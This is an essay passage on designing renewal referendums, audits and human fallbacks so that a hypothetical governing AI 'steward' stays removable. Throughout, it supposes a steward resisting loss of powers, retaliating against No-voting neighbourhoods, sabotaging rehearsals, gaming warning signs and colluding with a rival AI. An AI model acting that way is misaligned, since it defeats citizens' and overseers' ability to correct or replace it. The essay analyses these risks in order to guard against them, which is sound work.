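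The best objection to any fixed date is that it may fall during a flood or a war, when removing the steward would be reckless. A constitution could allow one short delay if several independent bodies agree. The steward should lose some powers during the delay so that it does not benefit from the emergency.

### One domain at a time

The code requires "unity of content", meaning that the parts of a question must have a real connection, so that voters don't have to accept or refuse unrelated measures together.

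The code makes a large exception for the complete revision of a constitution, and it counts a revision of several chapters as complete. Kazakhstan's new constitution would qualify, and Russia's 206 amendments probably would too. According to the code's explanatory notes, this can look like a way around the rule, but complete revisions often have to follow a more demanding procedure. That procedure gave little protection in Kazakhstan or Russia.

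Incumbents have good reason to prefer a single question. According to the theory that Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2015) tested on Oregon's school votes, an agenda setter should make one proposal rather than two when it has the choice.

A renewal vote could avoid the problem by asking about each of the steward's domains separately. Suppose 65% of voters like how the steward runs the water supply and 35% like how it handles planning permission. In a single vote, many people who dislike the planning decisions would still vote Yes to protect their water. With separate questions, the steward would keep the water supply and lose planning.

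This would also help with domains that grow between votes. Rost matches each way a mandate can grow with a different remedy:

- Constitutional limits restrain legislatures that keep handing over new tasks.
- Rules written before a crisis govern what the steward may do during one.
- An independent body decides disputes about where a domain ends.

Partial renewal could add that any new power expires at the next vote unless voters approve it by name.

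Separate votes would also test whether the steward accepts defeat, which may matter more. If voters took away its control of planning permission, everyone could see whether it handed over its files and stopped giving instructions, while little was at stake. A deceptive steward could give up planning without resisting, to keep a more important power, but if a steward resisted even this loss, the public would have a valuable warning.

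Domains may also be hard to separate. The steward can't plan reservoirs sensibly without knowing who will set water prices, and voters might leave it with one job but not the other. Powers that only make sense together would have to share a ballot question. Long ballots also tire voters, as Arizona's vote on 57 judges showed. A country could put two of eight domains to the vote each year, which would keep ballots short and cover all eight in four years.

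### Rehearsing the fallback

Rost argues that a formal power to override a steward is not enough if people can no longer use it in practice. For example, a written plan for a human water authority doesn't show that the authority could open the right valves.

Aviation has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automated systems could weaken their ability to recover when something went wrong. A country with a steward could require human staff to run each domain for two weeks a year, with the steward disconnected and outside inspectors present.

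Rehearsals would also give voters evidence about the risk of a failed handover. The voter in the earlier water example would vote No only if she put that risk below 20%. Suppose she starts with no idea of the risk and treats each rehearsal as a fair test of a real handover. Using Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from past results, she would put the risk at 1 in *n* + 2 after *n* successes in a row. That is 20% after three successful rehearsals, 17% after four and 10% after eight.

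Two weeks may not be a fair test, though. Staff who know that the steward will return can postpone maintenance and difficult decisions. The steward could also set up the system so that rehearsals go badly, or go so well that people underestimate how much they depend on the steward. Inspectors could reduce both risks by choosing the dates at random and sometimes extending a rehearsal without warning.

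The strongest objection to rehearsals is that, if the steward is much better at the job, people may get worse service, or even die, during one. Rehearsing for two weeks a year would expose them to that risk about 4% of the time. A country might reasonably accept this for water pricing but not for emergency medicine, where it would need simulations or parallel runs in which human staff make decisions that nobody carries out. If even that proved too dangerous, voters should know before the ballot that the fallback may not exist.

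### Should voters have to name a successor?

Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of its members, a procedure called a constructive vote of no confidence. The drafters of the 1949 constitution included it because parties that hated one another in the Weimar Republic could combine to bring down a government without being able to form a new one.

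Requiring a named successor gives people an alternative to choose and gives somebody a reason to campaign, but it also makes the incumbent safer. German deputies, who can vote out a chancellor only by electing a successor, had tried to do so only twice through 2025. In 1972 Rainer Barzel fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt, and East Germany's secret police had bribed at least one deputy in Barzel's own camp. In 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt.

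Suppose 40% of voters want to keep the steward, 35% want a human authority and 25% want a different AI. The steward would lose a plain renewal vote by 60% to 40%. But if voters can remove it only by agreeing on a successor, it stays, because neither alternative has a majority. In the terms of the agenda-setter model, the incumbent is then its own fallback, since it remains in office when voters can't agree on a replacement. It would also have an obvious reason to keep its opponents divided.

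In California's recall elections, voters decide whether to remove the governor and, as a separate question on the same ballot, choose a replacement in case the recall succeeds. In 2003 about 55% voted to remove Gray Davis, and Arnold Schwarzenegger won the second question with just under 49%. The weakness is that a successor can take office with fewer votes than were cast to keep the incumbent. Letting voters rank the candidates would help, and the Council of Europe's code allows ranked votes and run-offs when a referendum offers several options.

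A steward could have a named successor without the German rule. The law would name a human authority when the mandate began, and that authority would take over if a simple majority voted No. Voters could choose among rival plans in a second question. Everyone would know the fallback in advance, but opponents wouldn't have to agree on a better one.

The steward would still have years to criticise the named authority, and a weak or unpopular authority would help the steward nearly as much as having no fallback. Someone other than the steward or its developer should therefore choose the authority, set its budget, and be able to replace it well before the vote.

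### Secret ballots and public counts

The code treats ballot secrecy as a duty as well as a right, so a voter who shows a marked ballot paper loses that vote. This protects people whose employer or local official might otherwise demand proof of how they voted. The code also says nobody should publish the list of who voted, which matters most when opponents are boycotting.

A steward that knows people well may be able to guess their votes anyway. Auditors could check for retaliation by comparing how it treats different neighbourhoods after the vote. They should be able to see if repairs slow down where the No vote was high, but they might miss retaliation against a few individuals.

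Results from small polling stations make this kind of retaliation easier, because the steward would know which streets had opposed it. Combining the results of several stations before publication would hide those streets, but independent counts like Chile's depend on results sheets from individual tables. Larger polling stations are a reasonable compromise.

Paper ballots also allow a risk-limiting audit, which Colorado first used statewide in 2017. In the simplest version:

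1. Officials publish a result.
2. Members of the public roll dice to generate a random number, which determines which ballots to check.
3. Auditors examine those ballots by hand. They stop when the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough, and otherwise continue until they have counted every ballot.

In an audit with a 5% risk limit, a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of being accepted without a full hand count. If the result is correct, the audit usually needs relatively few ballots. A standard method needs about 150 on average to confirm a 60% majority, 950 for 54% and 15,000 for 51%. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the country.

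The steward's intelligence would be of little use against an audit of paper ballots sampled by dice, as long as the steward didn't choose the sample or run the software that located the ballots. But the audit can confirm only that the paper ballots support the announced result. If officials stuff boxes with false ballots, the audit will count them as real. The code therefore also requires comparing the number of people who voted with the number of ballots in the box, with observers from both sides present.

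Some voting systems give each voter a coded receipt that lets her check that the final count includes her ballot without revealing how she voted. Takoma Park, Maryland, used one in 2009. These systems can catch errors that observers would miss, but their guarantees depend on mathematics that few voters can check. In 2019 researchers found a flaw in a Swiss system that would have let insiders change votes while the published proof still appeared valid. An AI steward might find such flaws before anyone else, so coded receipts should only supplement paper ballots.

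### Who pays for the No?

Most judges win because nobody campaigns against them. The code calls for equal access to public broadcasting and equal public subsidies, and it bans authorities from spending public money on their own campaign. Elected officials may still campaign as politicians. An AI steward couldn't easily separate its official work from campaigning, because it could promote itself in any conversation with a resident, even one about a water bill.

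Britain has a workable system for funding both sides of a referendum. The Electoral Commission can appoint a lead campaign for each side. In the 2016 vote on leaving the European Union, each could receive up to £600,000 of public money, as well as free broadcasts and a free mailing. But such rules can let one side deny money to the other. In 2011, when Wales voted on its assembly's powers, the commission could appoint a lead campaign for both sides or for neither. The main No campaign didn't apply, so the Yes campaign got no grant either. A steward's supporters could use the same tactic against a No campaign, so its funding shouldn't depend on whether they apply.

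It would also need an AI of its own. Human campaigners can't hold millions of conversations or check millions of records, and the persuasion experiments suggest that an unanswered AI could decide a close vote. For the AI to be useful, the No campaign would need:

- a model from a different developer, trained separately from the steward;
- roughly as much computing power for the campaign as the steward may use;
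- the steward's full records, including the failures;
- anonymised copies of what the steward tells voters about renewal.

Human campaigners should decide what the AI argues for. They could also use it throughout the term to look for problems, because six weeks is too short to examine five years of decisions.

Rost notes that several superintelligent systems with different goals might check one another and that this would change parts of his analysis, though he doesn't work out how. The most serious objection is that if only a superintelligence can counter a superintelligent steward, the country has to build a second dangerous system to make the first one removable. The two might cooperate, or the challenger might try to take the steward's job.

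A weaker AI might be enough in many cases, because checking a claim is often easier than inventing one. To expose a false account of last year's water shortages, it would need the reservoir records but not the steward's ability to run reservoirs. It would help less if the dispute was about what would have happened under a different policy.

Public money can also go to a No campaign that doesn't want to win. If several groups apply, an independent body should pick one with a record of criticising the steward. If none applies, the country could hire lawyers to argue the case against renewal, though they are probably a poor substitute for citizens who are angry at the steward.

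### Making a No last

A winning No vote may still not take effect. Under the code, once voters reject a text in a binding referendum, the authorities may not adopt it without another referendum for a certain period, normally until the end of the legislature's term. The ordinary laws that soon revived parts of Chávez's package would therefore have breached the code, and arguably so would the court ruling that let Morales run again. Chávez's second referendum would not have breached it, because the code allows a ban on repeat votes but doesn't require one.

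A proposer can learn from repeat votes what will pass. Oregon's school districts could hold a limited number of further votes after a defeat. *If at First You Don't Succeed*, by Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, models these votes and estimates how much officials learned about voters over successive attempts. An AI steward would learn much faster, so a No vote should bar it from office for at least a full term.

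A law that bars a rejected steward from returning would have to define which systems count as the same steward. Otherwise, a developer could change the steward slightly, rename it and present it as a different system. The ban could cover any model derived from the rejected one, but that would also block an improved version that voters might want. The fairest exception to the ban is to let citizens start an early vote by petition, without help from the steward or its developer.

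If serious irregularities lead to the annulment of a whole referendum, the code requires a new one. Without a further rule, a losing steward could also gain months in office by casting doubt on the count in court. The fallback should take over while any dispute continues, and the steward's access to pumps and records should end on the last day of its mandate unless human officials renew that access.

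Dixon and Landau argue that presidents are more likely to leave if they may return after a term out of office, because a permanent ban gives them more reason to resist. Similarly, if a steward cares about continuing its work, a No vote that excludes it for one term might be easier to enforce than one that permanently deletes it. Voters would also have several years to see how the human authority performed. But the steward might spend those years advising the people who replaced it, so the exclusion should cover advisory work.

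Dixon and Landau are more sceptical of a proposal to require a larger majority each time a president seeks another term. For a steward, the bar might be 50% at the first renewal, 55% at the second and 60% at the third. The rising bar would offset the advantages of long experience in office, but a simple majority is easier to defend. An incumbent with 58% support at the third renewal might feel cheated and refuse to leave, and many of its voters would agree.

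The rules also need protection. In South Korea, a constitutional amendment that lengthens the president's term or allows re-election can benefit only future presidents, and a country could adopt the same rule for stewards. Dixon and Landau doubt that such a rule is enough alone, because an incumbent can still look for a helpful court.

### Warning signs between votes

Before a vote is stolen, a country can measure several signs that its steward has become irremovable. The people who measure them should preferably not depend on the steward for their data.

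Opposition spending is the simplest measure. Researchers can track how much money the No side raises, how many people donate, and how many are willing to act as named observers. If these numbers fall to almost nothing, people may be content, or they may think opposition is hopeless or dangerous. Interviews with former donors could help researchers tell which.

Forecasts are more informative if forecasters estimate *b* from the test for a rubber stamp (the chance that the steward would win if most people privately wanted it gone) as well as its overall chance of winning. If the typical estimate of *b* rises from 10% to 60% over two terms, something has gone wrong with the vote, even if the steward is still popular. A wide range of estimates suggests that nobody knows how secure the vote is. However, the situation forecasters are judging may never occur, in which case nobody will find out who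 was right.

Researchers can also compare official results with anonymous polls. People may hide their opinions from pollsters too, but a list experiment makes it safer to answer. Half the sample sees three harmless statements and says only how many are true of them. The other half does the same with those three plus "I want the steward replaced". If the averages are 1.40 and 1.75, about 35% of people want it replaced. If only 20% say so when asked directly, 15% of the public is probably hiding its view.

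When Timothy Frye and colleagues tried this in Russia in early 2015, they estimated support for Putin at about 80%, within 10 points of what people said openly. So the method doesn't automatically find hidden opposition. With 1,000 people in each half, the estimate could also easily be off by 7 points either way, so a small gap between it and the open answers means little. A survey about a steward should be on paper, because people may not believe that anything online is anonymous.

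The last sign is whether voters have ever taken a domain away. Suppose each of eight domains has a 10% chance of rejection whenever it comes up for renewal. After two rounds, the steward still has a 19% chance of having lost nothing. After five, the chance is 1.5%, so an unbroken record would deserve investigation. If the right rate is closer to the 1% typical of judges, the chance of five rounds without a loss is 67%, so the same record would be unremarkable.

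A single withdrawal may also prove less than it seems to. In the European Union, national parliaments can object to a proposed law on the grounds that the matter should be left to individual countries. Rost describes how twelve of them did so in 2012, enough to force a review for the first time. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but it rejected the parliaments' objection and said the reason was a lack of support among governments. A steward that knew which signs people were watching could likewise give up a domain it no longer wanted, or tolerate a feeble opposition. Losing a domain it had openly campaigned to keep would be harder to fake.
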